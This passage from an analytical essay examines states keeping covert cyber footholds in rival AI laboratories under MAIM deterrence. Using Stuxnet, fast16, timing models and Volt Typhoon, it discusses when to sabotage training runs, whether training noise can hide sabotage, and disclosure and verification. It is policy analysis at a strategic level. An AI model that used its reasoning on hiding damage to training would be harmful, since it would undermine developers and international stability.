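The loss can therefore be much larger than the value of one foothold. The earlier example valued a foothold's intelligence at 4.3 units. If the same flaw supports five other footholds of equal value, and exposing it would end half of them, the expected loss rises to about 15 units. Agencies or allies who had no part in the attack may bear much of that loss.

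### What Stuxnet achieved and exposed

The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz plant is the main public case in which one operation led to all four kinds of exposure. According to Axelrod and Iliev, it temporarily disabled 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges and went undetected for 17 months. It damaged the machines gradually, while the control panel showed nothing wrong.

Other accounts also give the figure of 1,000 but differ on the total. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Natanz had 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, and Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) gives about 9,000. Many installed machines were not enriching uranium, which probably explains most of the difference. Stuxnet therefore disabled about a fifth of the centrifuges if we use the lower total, and about a ninth if we use the higher one.

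Iran recovered fairly quickly, but how quickly depends on the measure. Axelrod and Iliev say it seems to have repaired the damage within two months. But the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) found that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell below 4,000 in late 2009 or early 2010, began to rise again only in late 2010, and reached about 6,000 by early 2011. The Institute thinks the fall was probably related to Stuxnet.

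Axelrod and Iliev estimate that the attack probably delayed Iran by about six months, which would just meet Delaney's minimum for significant sabotage. But by their own figures, Iran lost a fifth of its machines for two months, which is only about 12 days of output. The rest of the delay would have to come from investigation, caution or the slower recovery in the Institute's data.

In return for this delay, the attackers lost several things:

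- Iran could remove the code from its machines, which ended the foothold.
- The code used four zero-days. Once software makers knew about them, they could fix them for everyone, including any other targets the attackers were holding in reserve.
- Owners of infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere learned that breaches of industrial control systems were a real danger. Axelrod and Iliev count this as a benefit, since it helped American defenders, but it also helped America's rivals.
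- Most experts came to blame the United States and Israel, though neither has formally accepted responsibility. The attack also broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer.

Axelrod and Iliev think the Stuxnet attackers may have given too little weight to the wider consequences because they did not expect the code to escape from Natanz. Iran attacked Saudi and American targets soon after Stuxnet became public, but the timing alone does not prove that these attacks were revenge.

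Exposing one tool may also have helped expose others. Paulson and Griffin name Flame, Duqu and Gauss as related to Stuxnet, and all three became public after it did. That order is consistent with investigators recognising related tools more easily after studying the first, but they might have found the others anyway.

Some sabotage tools stay secret for longer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in April 2026 the security company SentinelOne documented fast16, a tool from 2005 that falsified the results of high-precision calculations. Its main features had stayed out of the public record for about 21 years. According to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, leaked NSA files mention the tool, and SentinelOne found evidence that the United States may have developed it. The mention shows only that the NSA knew of the tool, not that it wrote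 it.

Fast16 resembles covert sabotage of AI training more closely than Stuxnet does, because it corrupted calculations rather than breaking machines. But there is no public account of how much damage it did. It may have stayed secret because victims trusted the false results, or because it achieved too little for anyone to notice.

### Whether a tool works again after its first use

*Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018) distinguishes single-use cyberweapons from perishable ones, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A weapon is single-use if the target fixes the flaw after the first attack, and perishable if it gradually stops working even when nobody uses it. Most cyberweapons are perishable, but not necessarily single-use.

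Carissa Hall made the case for reuse in her master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability* (2017). She points out that a used weapon stops working only after the target notices the attack and finds the flaw, someone writes and tests a fix, and every owner of the affected software installs it. Until then, the attacker may be able to use the weapon again, against the same target or another one.

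These steps can take a long time. Hall cites a study by Bilge and Dumitras in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before discovery, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Installing the fix may take longer still. Hall and Rowe report that programmers fixed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, in April 2014, but only half of the 600,000 websites at risk installed the fix within two months. In January 2017, a search still found almost 200,000 vulnerable devices.

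If attacks face a constant risk of discovery and last 312 days on average, about 31 per cent stay undiscovered for a year. Like dwell times, that figure leaves out attacks nobody found. It is also a poor guide to sabotage, which victims are more likely to notice than theft.

Hall acknowledges that dramatic effects attract governments and the press, bring more people into the investigation, and may close off every target at once. Her argument for reuse therefore applies best when the effects are hidden and the owner is careless. An AI laboratory that had just lost six months of work would look hard for the cause, even if it had been careless before.

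Two parts of her argument do apply to AI companies. She notes that organisations that must run continuously find it hard to stop and install fixes. A training cluster is very expensive to stop. She also notes that victims often share details with only a few agencies, which may communicate badly with each other. If one laboratory keeps an attack quiet to protect its reputation, the next laboratory may still have the same flaw.

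### Whether the unpredictability of AI training hides sabotage

An attacker would lose much less if the target never realised it had been attacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI training offers this possibility. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so if a rival sabotaged a run, the developers might blame bad luck for the disappointing model. Hendrycks et al. compare such covert sabotage to Stuxnet, and expect some attacks to cause severe disruption with little diplomatic damage.

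The comparison with Stuxnet supports them up to a point. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, which gave Iranian engineers an innocent explanation for the failures. But Albright, Brannan and Walrond found in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that more centrifuges failed than expected. International inspectors had recorded problems by February 2010. Normal breakage hid the cause for a time, but people inside and outside Iran could see that something was wrong.

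The better developers can forecast their results, the less sabotage this unpredictability can hide. Suppose a laboratory's forecasts are typically wrong by one month of progress (their standard deviation). A model that falls short by one month would surprise nobody, since ordinary luck produces a result at least that bad in about one run in six. A shortfall of six months is six standard deviations, which nobody would put down to luck, so the large setbacks a state would most want to cause are the hardest to hide.

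Damage spread over many runs can still show up in their average. If 16 runs each fall half a month short, any one of them looks normal. But random errors tend to cancel out, so the typical error in the average of 16 runs is only a quarter of a month. An average shortfall of half a month is twice that, and luck alone would produce one at least that large only about 2 per cent of the time.

Besides checking the final result, the laboratory can also compare its records with those of earlier runs, or repeat part of the work on different machines. If the repeat succeeds, the developers have good reason to examine the original machines. Repeating a whole run may be too expensive, which leaves some room for hidden damage, but central records like those Anthropic plans would let software look for patterns across many runs.

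People who suspect sabotage are more likely to investigate. Iran's engineers had little reason to expect an attack like Stuxnet, but AI companies can now read proposals to sabotage them. Hendrycks and colleagues also want it to be common knowledge that each side is ready to sabotage the other. A laboratory that believes this will ask whether a rival is responsible whenever a training run goes badly.

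The laboratory may then suspect sabotage that did not happen. Suppose 10 per cent of runs fail for ordinary reasons, and the laboratory believes there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival has ruined any particular run. When a run fails, it will put the chance of sabotage at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10), or about 17 per cent. If its initial estimate were 20 per cent, the same failure would raise it to 71 per cent. The laboratory can thus blame a rival country for a programming error made by its own staff.

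The uncertainty is a problem for the saboteur too, who can't be sure the operation worked if bad luck could also explain a disappointing model.

### A model of when to use access

An attack may be worth carrying out even if it is likely to end the access, but the state must decide whether to attack now or wait for a more important occasion. In Axelrod and Iliev's simple 2014 model of this choice, a state sees each year how much it could gain by using its access and decides whether to act. The best policy is to act only when the gain reaches a set threshold.

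A low threshold wastes the access on minor occasions. With a high one, the state may still be waiting when the access disappears. Axelrod and Iliev calculate what the access is worth under any given threshold:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *w*(*P* − *S*)]

The symbols mean the following:

- *V* is the value of the access over its whole life.
- *s* is the stakes, meaning what the state would gain by using the access this year.
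- *T* is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which the state acts.
- Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year.
- *G*(*T*) is the average gain in the years when they do.
- *w* is the value today of one unit of gain next year, again 0.9.
- *P* is persistence, the chance that access still works next year if the state does not use it now.
- *S* is stealth, the chance that access still works next year if the state does use it now.

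The formula above comes from the two things that can happen in a year. If the stakes reach the threshold, the state gains *G*(*T*) and keeps the access with probability *S*, for a total value of *G*(*T*) + *wSV*. If they don't, it gains nothing that year and keeps the access with probability *P*, for a value of *wPV*. Weighting each value by its probability and adding the results gives an equation with *V* on both sides, which can be solved for *V* to get the formula.

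In Axelrod and Iliev's first example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. The example's persistence is 80 per cent and its stealth is 40 per cent. With a threshold of 3, the stakes are high enough to act on in four years out of six, and the average gain in those years is 4.5. The value of the access is then 3 / (0.28 + 0.24), or about 5.8. Waiting for a 4 lowers it to about 5.4, while acting on a 2 gives almost the same value as acting on a 3.

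Persistence and stealth both make access more valuable, but persistence favours waiting while stealth favours using it sooner. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, if stealth is half of persistence, a state with 10 per cent persistence should use its access whatever the stakes, because it will probably lose it anyway. With 100 per cent persistence, it should wait for stakes of at least 4. If persistence stays at 80 per cent and stealth rises from 10 to 80 per cent, the best threshold for the stakes falls from 3 to 1, because a state that can reuse its access has little reason to save it.

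One of Axelrod and Iliev's examples concerns trade rather than hacking. In September 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need, to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but it and other countries then invested in sources outside China. Axelrod and Iliev think China could have kept this ability for years and wasted it on a fairly minor dispute.

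They also thought China could no longer use the same pressure, but in 2025 it restricted rare-earth exports during its trade conflict with the United States, which seriously worried manufacturers. The importing countries had known about their weakness for 15 years and had not fixed it. Hall's point applies here too, because an attacker loses an option only when the target fixes the weakness.

### A worked case with one very large stake

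A die models international politics poorly because one crisis can matter more than many ordinary years combined. Axelrod and Iliev suggest stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 as a better model. In this example, each is equally likely every year, *w* is 0.9, and using the access always ends it, so *S* is zero.

With 95 per cent persistence, the best threshold for using the access is 16. The stakes reach 16 in one year out of three, and the gain then averages 24, the mean of 16 and 32. The access is worth (1/3 × 24) / (0.145 + 1/3 × 0.855), or 18.6. Waiting for 32 is almost as good, at 18.55. With 50 per cent persistence, the best threshold falls to 8 and the access is worth 12.0.

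If using access always ends it, a state should use it when the gain now is greater than *wPV*, the expected value of waiting. At 95 per cent persistence, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 18.6, or 15.9, so stakes of 16 are just enough to justify using it. At 50 per cent, waiting is worth only 5.4, so stakes of 8 are more than enough.

| Persistence | Best threshold | Value of the access | Chance of an attack in any year that access still works |
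|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 32 | 19.0 | 17% |
| 95% | 16 | 18.6 | 33% |
| 87% | 16 | 16.7 | 33% |
| 50% | 8 | 12.0 | 50% |
| 23% | 4 | 10.7 | 67% |
| 13% | 2 | 10.5 | 83% |

Three of these rows use earlier survival figures: 87 per cent for RAND's zero-days, 23 per cent if defenders found such flaws ten times as fast, and 13 per cent for Mandiant's espionage cases. If AI sped up flaw-finding that much, an attacker relying on a single flaw would lower its threshold from 16 to 4. Axelrod and Iliev made the same argument about the growing market for zero-days. When more people search for flaws, each flaw lasts less time, so its owner has more reason to use it early.

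A lower threshold also means acting on weaker evidence. Suppose an attack is worth 32 if the rival is secretly breaking an agreement and nothing if it isn't. A state with 95 per cent persistence should attack only if it thinks the chance of cheating is at least 50 per cent, because its threshold of 15.9 is about half of 32. That minimum falls to 17 per cent at 50 per cent persistence and to 7 per cent at 23 per cent persistence. A state that attacked as soon as the chance reached 7 per cent would be wrong 13 times out of 14.

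AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that states may misread a rival's normal AI activity as a threat and sabotage it needlessly. States with short-lived access would be particularly likely to make this mistake, because they might lose that access while waiting for better information.

### Where the assumptions fail

To apply the model, a state must know how persistent and stealthy its access is, and the earlier estimates of survival show how hard that is. Moderate errors do the attacker fairly little harm. If true persistence is 50 per cent but the state believes it is 95 per cent and sets its threshold at 16, its access is worth 11.4 instead of 12.0. A threshold of 32 would reduce that value much further, to 8.5. Even the smaller error matters a great deal to the target, because raising the threshold from 8 to 16 lowers the chance of an attack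 in a given year from one in two to one in three.

Axelrod and Iliev also treat each year's stakes as independent of the last. They say this is unsuitable for very short periods, and it seems unsuitable for an AI race over any period, because a rival close to a decisive advance this year will probably be closer next year. If the stakes are 8 now and will certainly be 16 next year, a state with 95 per cent persistence should wait, because waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 16, or 13.7. With 50 per cent persistence, waiting is worth only 7.2, so the state should attack now because it can't rely on still having access next year.

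The stakes may also rise and then fall suddenly. Axelrod and Iliev observe that delaying Iran's nuclear program would have been worth much less once Iran could make a nuclear weapon. Sabotaging an AI project might similarly lose most of its value once the rival had finished the model and copied it elsewhere. A state that waits for the stakes to peak may therefore act too late.

The model includes only one means of access. A spare foothold that survives the attack has much the same effect as stealth, because the state can act again. If the state has a 31 per cent chance of still having some way in next year, the best threshold at 50 per cent persistence falls from 8 to 4, while the threshold at 95 per cent persistence remains 16. Spares therefore make a state more willing to attack when its access is short-lived. The value of lost intelligence makes it less willing, since a foothold that provides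 useful intelligence every year is worth more to keep.

Retaliation may be the most important omission. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Suppose a state expects to lose 10 units to retaliation each time it attacks, either as a certain loss of 10 or as a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. The best threshold then rises from 16 to 32 at 95 per cent persistence, and from 8 to 16 at 50 per cent. The prospect of retaliation makes a state wait longer in both cases, but a state whose access is less likely to last still attacks sooner.

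The consequences for the attacker depend on whether the target can identify it. Wildeford and Delaney expect attribution to become harder as AI systems learn to imitate other countries' hackers. But they also think a target might threaten massive retaliation in advance. If it then blamed the wrong country, that country would suffer the retaliation instead of the attacker.

### Now or never

Paulson and Griffin think the idea of stakes is too vague to guide a decision. In a tense political situation, they argue, officials treat everything as high stakes. They also object that the 2014 model leaves out losses after discovery, so it may encourage states to use cyberweapons early and often. Their alternative drops the threshold and asks in which year an attack has the highest value:

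*V*(*τ*) = *P*^*τ* · *w*^*τ* · *G*(*τ*) + Σ *w*^*t* · [*G*(*t*) · *S*^(*t*−*τ*) + *L*(*t*) · (1 − *S*^(*t*−*τ*))]

Here *τ* is the year of the attack, and the sum covers every later year *t*. *G* is the expected gain in a year, and *L*, a negative number, is the expected loss in a year once the target has discovered the attack. *S*^(*t*−*τ*) is the chance that the attack is still undiscovered in year *t*. *P*, *w* and *S* have roughly the same meaning as before.

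Paulson and Griffin prove that a state should attack immediately or never if gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a steady rate. Suppose the target always discovers the attack, and the attacker then loses 1 unit every year afterwards through damaged relations and lost opportunities. At *w* = 0.9, these future losses are worth 9 units today. The state should attack now if the gain is more than 9 units, and otherwise never. Waiting has no benefit, because the gain will be no larger next year and the access may be gone.

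*P* appears only in the formula's first term, so the formula wrongly counts the later gains and losses even if the state loses access before the planned attack. Correcting this doesn't change the rule, because a worthwhile attack is still most valuable if made now, and a harmful one never becomes worthwhile. The correction could change the paper's results for gains that vary over time.

For that case they simulated gains that rise or fall at random each year. In one set of 10,000 trials, small yearly changes usually favoured waiting until the last of ten periods, whereas large changes favoured acting near the start. With inputs chosen to represent Stuxnet, however, small changes always favoured acting at once, while with larger changes immediate action was best only about 35 per cent of the time. The simulations also identify the best moment with hindsight, which no government has when it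 decides.

Both models imply that the attackers were right to use Stuxnet early, but this is weak evidence for either model, because each can fit most events after the fact if its inputs are chosen freely. Paulson and Griffin put Stuxnet's persistence at only 20 per cent, and Axelrod and Iliev call it low because Stuxnet needed four zero-days. But if each flaw had the 87 per cent chance of surviving a year that RAND's data imply, and they survived independently, all four would have a 57 per cent chance of lasting a year.

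Axelrod and Iliev also find that a state should use its access at once if the stakes never change. A state has good reason to wait only if it expects that a better occasion may arise. A state that can't say what it is waiting for, or why its access will last until then, may be keeping the access mainly because it has already paid for it.

### When access is about to disappear

So far we have assumed that persistence is the same every year. In practice, it may drop suddenly when the target announces a security upgrade or a move to a new site. The intruder then has a deadline and may attack over something it would otherwise have ignored.

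The worked case shows how strong this pressure can be. A state's access has 95 per cent persistence, so the state normally acts only when the stakes reach 16. Its rival then announces a move that the access has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving. If the access survives, persistence returns to 95 per cent. Waiting this year is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 18.6, or about 3.3, instead of 15.9. The threshold falls from 16 to 4, so the chance of an attack this year rises from 33 to 67 per cent.

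The target may still be right to move. If it stays, there is a 91 per cent chance that the intruder will eventually attack. The announced move reduces this to 73 per cent, though it makes an attack this year more likely. If the intruder doesn't learn about the move in time, its threshold stays at 16 and the chance that it ever attacks falls to 45 per cent, so in this example keeping the date secret helps the target more than the move itself does.

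| Target's decision | Chance of an attack this year | Chance of an attack at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the old site | 33% | 91% |
| Announce the move | 67% | 73% |
| Move without the intruder knowing | 33% | 45% |

An AI company can keep a password change secret, but rivals usually notice a new data centre long before it opens. An intruder with access to the company's mail may learn the date of even a secret upgrade. The company could still avoid announcing which accounts and systems it will replace, so the intruder cannot tell whether its own access is at risk.

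Upgrading early may protect a company more than keeping the upgrade secret. In the example, even an intruder who knows about the upgrade will not attack if the stakes are only 1 or 2, so a foreign state has little reason to act while the company's work is unremarkable. If the company waits for a major breakthrough, the intruder faces high stakes and a deadline at the same time. The six-month switch that the SL5 Task Force proposes carries this danger if companies begin it only after such a breakthrough.

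States worried about losing their chance to attack a rival long before computer networks existed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect a bid for AI dominance to create the same temptation to strike first. Yet the United States attacked neither country, although it could see its advantage disappearing. Leaders may have expected retaliation, doubted that an attack would work, or hoped that they could tolerate losing the advantage.

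Covert sabotage might be more tempting than those strikes, because leaders can hope to go unidentified. It also leaves them less time to reconsider. A government could watch China's nuclear programme develop over several years, but an intruder may learn on Monday that the company will close the account it is using on Friday. Officials who had not already decided what would justify an attack would then have four days to judge the evidence, the likely retaliation and the intelligence they would lose.

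## Whether hidden access can support a threat

A state with hidden access to a rival's AI project can attack the project, or it can threaten to attack and hope the rival holds back. The state gives up much less if the threat works, because it keeps its access and gives the rival nothing to retaliate for. MAIM depends on such threats, since its advocates want to deter rivals from attempting superintelligence. But a threat works only if the rival believes it, and hidden access is useful because the rival doesn't know where it is.

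### What has to be true

For hidden access to deter a rival, five premises have to hold:

1. The access lasts until the state needs it.
2. The state knows that the access still works.
3. The rival believes that the state can sabotage its project.
4. Sabotage would delay the project long enough to matter.
5. The state has some means left if the rival starts again.

On most of the survival estimates above, a single foothold is unlikely to last for years. MAIM's defenders can reply that no particular foothold has to last. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival considers it an unacceptable risk. Suppose three rivals each have an 18 per cent chance of ready access, as in the earlier invented example. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one rival can act is 45 per cent. They probably aren't independent, because one rebuild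 could shut out all three.

The second premise is hard to satisfy because every check on the access risks exposing it. Deterrence can work without this premise, because a rival will hold back if it believes the threat, even if the access disappeared last month. But if the rival tests the threat and the government that promised sabotage finds its access gone, that government must either back down or turn to something harsher, such as a missile strike.

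Abecassis of MIRI doubts the fourth premise. Developers measure a model's performance throughout training, so they may notice interference early and return to the last good version. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never halted it. He admits the sample is small, and a game's outcome depends on what its players assume about sabotage.

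Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because a rival that expects sabotage has to divert resources from research to protection. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, who defends MAIM, adds that stealing a rival's model could serve the same purpose as sabotage, since it narrows the rival's lead.

The more a rival hopes to gain by winning the race, the more likely it must think sabotage is to succeed before it will prefer a shared slowdown. Suppose that winning is worth 100 units to the rival, a shared slowdown is worth 40, and an attempt to win that sabotage defeats is worth −10. If the rival thinks sabotage has a probability *q* of defeating its attempt, the expected value of racing is 100 × (1 − *q*) − 10*q*. This is less than the value of the slowdown only if *q* is above about 55 per cent.

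| Value of winning | Cost of a defeated bid | Chance of defeat needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 500 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 64% |

The second row illustrates Abecassis's argument that delay alone won't deter a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that a rival will. In the last two rows, the rival expects a defeated bid to lead to a wider conflict, so a smaller chance of defeat is enough to deter it. Much of the deterrence then comes from the fear of war, and the foothold matters less. Cautious leaders might hold back at lower odds of defeat than these, because they would hate to lose such a large investment.

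On the fifth premise, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival can rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere, and by then the attacker may have lost its other footholds because of the first attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would respond by escalating, because they think a rival that carries on and hardens its project despite warnings would confirm its hostile intentions and justify stronger measures. RAND's Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to hit only the few sites that can run the largest training jobs, but even that would mean bombing a nuclear power.

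### The disclosure problem

The third premise, that the rival believes the threat, causes the most difficulty. Gartzke and Lindsay explain why in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) by comparing cyber operations with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign officers because seeing a missile did little to help anyone stop it. But a cyber operation usually fails once the target knows how it works. If a government describes its access in enough detail to convince the rival, the rival can use those details to close it, but without any details the threat sounds the same as a bluff.

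Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the state has ready access. If states without access would make the same vague threat as often as states with it, hearing the threat leaves the rival's estimate at 30 per cent. If they would make it only half as often, the estimate rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5), or about 46 per cent. That is still too low to deter in the first row of the table, even if ready access always led to successful sabotage. Proof of access would raise the estimate to nearly 100 per cent. But if the rival then had a 90 per cent chance of closing the access before the state could act, the threat would do very little to deter it.

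Gartzke and Lindsay allow an exception for access that the target can't remove quickly. If a company needed three months to replace compromised equipment, a government could reveal its access and demand a halt to training during those months. This might stop one training run, but the threat would end once the company had replaced the equipment.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, recommend that governments deciding whether to reveal a secret capability consider whether it is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet military was likely to resist an expensive overhaul of its communications. But the United States kept its ability to track Soviet missile submarines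 secret. After a spy ring revealed this to the Soviets, they developed countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the lost capability.

A foothold in an AI laboratory is a poor capability to reveal, because it may be the only one the state has and the laboratory can often close it easily. According to Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?*, states are more likely to reveal a capability that they could duplicate. A state with ten footholds might therefore reveal one, though the resulting search could uncover some of the others.

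A state could also reveal the effect and hide the method. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. A state could similarly announce a time and then interrupt a rival's work for an hour. But unlike a stealth aircraft, a foothold is in the rival's own systems, where engineers can search until they find it or replace everything. An hour's interruption also wouldn't prove that the state could cause a six-month delay.

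A government may accept losing its covert access if the alternative is worse. According to Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, states might reveal secret capabilities during a crisis to substitute for direct military action, reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or make up for weakness on the battlefield. A government about to bomb a data centre might first reveal its access to give the rival a last chance to stop.

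### Reputation and the Geneva meeting

A state known for getting into difficult networks may be able to deter rivals without revealing any current access. Gartzke and Lindsay call this general deterrence, as distinct from deterring a particular opponent in a particular crisis. They think the United States probably gained some general deterrence when Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks showed what American hackers could do. But many American officials condemned those disclosures because they exposed methods the hackers had relied on.

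A December 2024 meeting in Geneva offers a partial test of whether hidden access can support a threat. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at the meeting tacitly acknowledged China's role in the Volt Typhoon intrusions to members of the outgoing Biden administration. Schneier (2025), in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes the Journal's description of the key remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation took them as an admission and a warning about Taiwan. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* adds that American officials concluded that China wanted the intrusions to scare the United States out of a conflict over Taiwan.

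The evidence is thin, because SecurityWeek and Schneier both rely on the Journal, whose sources were anonymous. Some retellings are also more definite than the quotations support. For example, WLS-AM's *China admits conducting cyberattacks against US* (2025) says that a top Chinese leader admitted the attacks. China publicly denies any involvement. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at SentinelOne, told the Journal that an official would probably acknowledge the intrusions, even privately, only if told to by the top of the government. If he is right and the report is accurate, the warning was deliberate.

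China would have given up very little by making the reported remarks, because American agencies had already published the group's methods and the remarks did not identify any particular foothold. The Americans seem to have understood the message, though nobody knows whether it would restrain the United States in a crisis over Taiwan.

This kind of threat works better against many utilities than against one AI laboratory. If China had an independent 5 per cent chance of access to each of 100 utilities, it would have a 99 per cent chance of access to at least one, compared with 5 per cent for a single laboratory at the same odds. The United States could also find several footholds in utilities and still fear that others remained. A laboratory is more likely to search and rebuild its systems if it fears an intruder with a reputation for getting in, so the reputation that deters its government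 may also shorten the intruder's access.

### The dispute over MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja answer many of MAIM's critics by distinguishing it from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a dangerous project before its owner can use it. The threat can therefore deter even if the rival would never learn who carried out the sabotage. They also argue that a threat can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has brought down the American power grid.

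That example supports hidden access less than it seems to. The generals left unclear what would trigger a response, but everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons. A state that relies on secret footholds leaves its rival unsure whether it has a weapon, as well as what would trigger its use, and a software update could remove the footholds. The grid may also have survived for other reasons, such as nobody wanting to attack it in peacetime.

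Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would carry out the threat. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States might think a Chinese warning was a bluff. They describe an alternative policy in which a state promises massive retaliation for sabotage, hardens its AI projects and conceals their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on its limits.

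Delaney has since put numbers on his doubts, using the case of an American lead:

- a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely;
- a 60 per cent chance that, if so, it will sabotage American projects enough to delay them by six months;
- a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down.

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. He treats the three judgements as largely independent, but the multiplication is valid even if they aren't, because each assumes that the earlier ones hold. A lack of ready access is only one way the second step could fail.

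Mazarr rejects threats of sabotage altogether. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment will give one country complete dominance. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States to keep up in AI, watch its rivals closely, and hide, disperse and harden its own systems. He thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to win by striking first.

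Mazarr's proposal also has problems. If China hid and dispersed its projects too, the United States would have more trouble gathering the intelligence he considers essential. Neither side could easily trust a promise not to attack if it kept finding the other's footholds in its systems. Mazarr also concedes that his assessment could change if there were a single threshold that made one side fear strategic defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI systems that do all AI research could create such a threshold. Much of their disagreement with Mazarr is therefore about a question that research on deterrence cannot settle, which is how suddenly AI will advance.

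### Leaving projects open to sabotage

Better security may endanger peace if that peace depends on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against fortifying large data centres, similar to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja ask states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

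Neither text asks companies to leave ordinary software unpatched, but Delaney says a consistent supporter of MAIM might recommend against pursuing the highest security level, so that rivals could see into AI projects and stop them with cyberattacks instead of missiles. He doesn't endorse this, and says that someone who preferred an American race would harden the data centres.

States would find an agreement to stay vulnerable to hackers much harder to police than a limit on missile defence. Missile defences need large radars and launch sites, which satellites can photograph, but satellite images cannot show whether a company has changed its passwords. Computer security also protects against criminals and spies as well as saboteurs, while missile defences protect only against missiles.

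Weak security would let in attackers other than the rival that the policy is supposed to reassure. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want strong information security to keep powerful models away from terrorists. No company can tune its defences so that only one government gets through. A compromise such as RAND's SL4, which would still leave a company open to a leading power's top-priority attack, might let in Russia as well as China. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects because it can't otherwise compete in AI. If a third state stole a model, deterrence would also have to cover whatever that state built with it.

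Governments may not be able to keep AI projects vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* suggests AI-driven advances in surveillance could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep thieves out. A government that wanted these companies to stay vulnerable to foreign sabotage would have to persuade them to accept losses for the sake of international stability.

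### When the rival finds the access

A state that keeps hidden access to a rival's projects only to enforce an agreement may still damage the agreement if the rival discovers the access. Suppose that two countries each keep three footholds in the other's projects and replace any that they lose. If each foothold independently has a 15 per cent chance of discovery a year, the chance that neither country finds one in five years is less than 1 per cent. An agreement that relies on covert access therefore has to survive the discovery of that access.

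The damage would depend on what the rival thought the access was for. According to SecurityWeek, the United States regards Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation but sees Salt Typhoon, which compromised senior officials' calls and messages, as similar to its own espionage. Countries might therefore tolerate access used only to gather information. But AI Frontiers warns that spies who monitor a rival's progress could also steal the research needed to catch up, which gives the rival another reason to object.

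A foothold prepared for sabotage would do more harm if discovered, because it could look like a plan to cripple the rival's AI work and then race ahead. The rival might leave the agreement or turn away inspectors, arguing that anything inspectors learned about a site would help future sabotage. The enforcer could then lose both its covert access and the information it gets from inspections.

### Inspection and shutdown by agreement

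Hendrycks and colleagues include open arrangements in their scheme alongside covert ones.

| Task | Covert means | Agreed means |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what a rival is doing | Espionage | Verification, including inspection |
| Stop a dangerous project | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. Such a system would analyse the code and commands at a site and report only whether the site was creating a forbidden kind of model. Human inspectors doing the same job might learn or leak secrets. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, so neither could simply supply its own.

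A joint off-switch would let the parties to an agreement shut down AI work at a declared site. It would support a threat better than a foothold does, because both sides could test it openly and admitting that it existed would not weaken it. A country could still disconnect the switch, but the next test would reveal this, whereas a state may not notice for months that it has lost a foothold.

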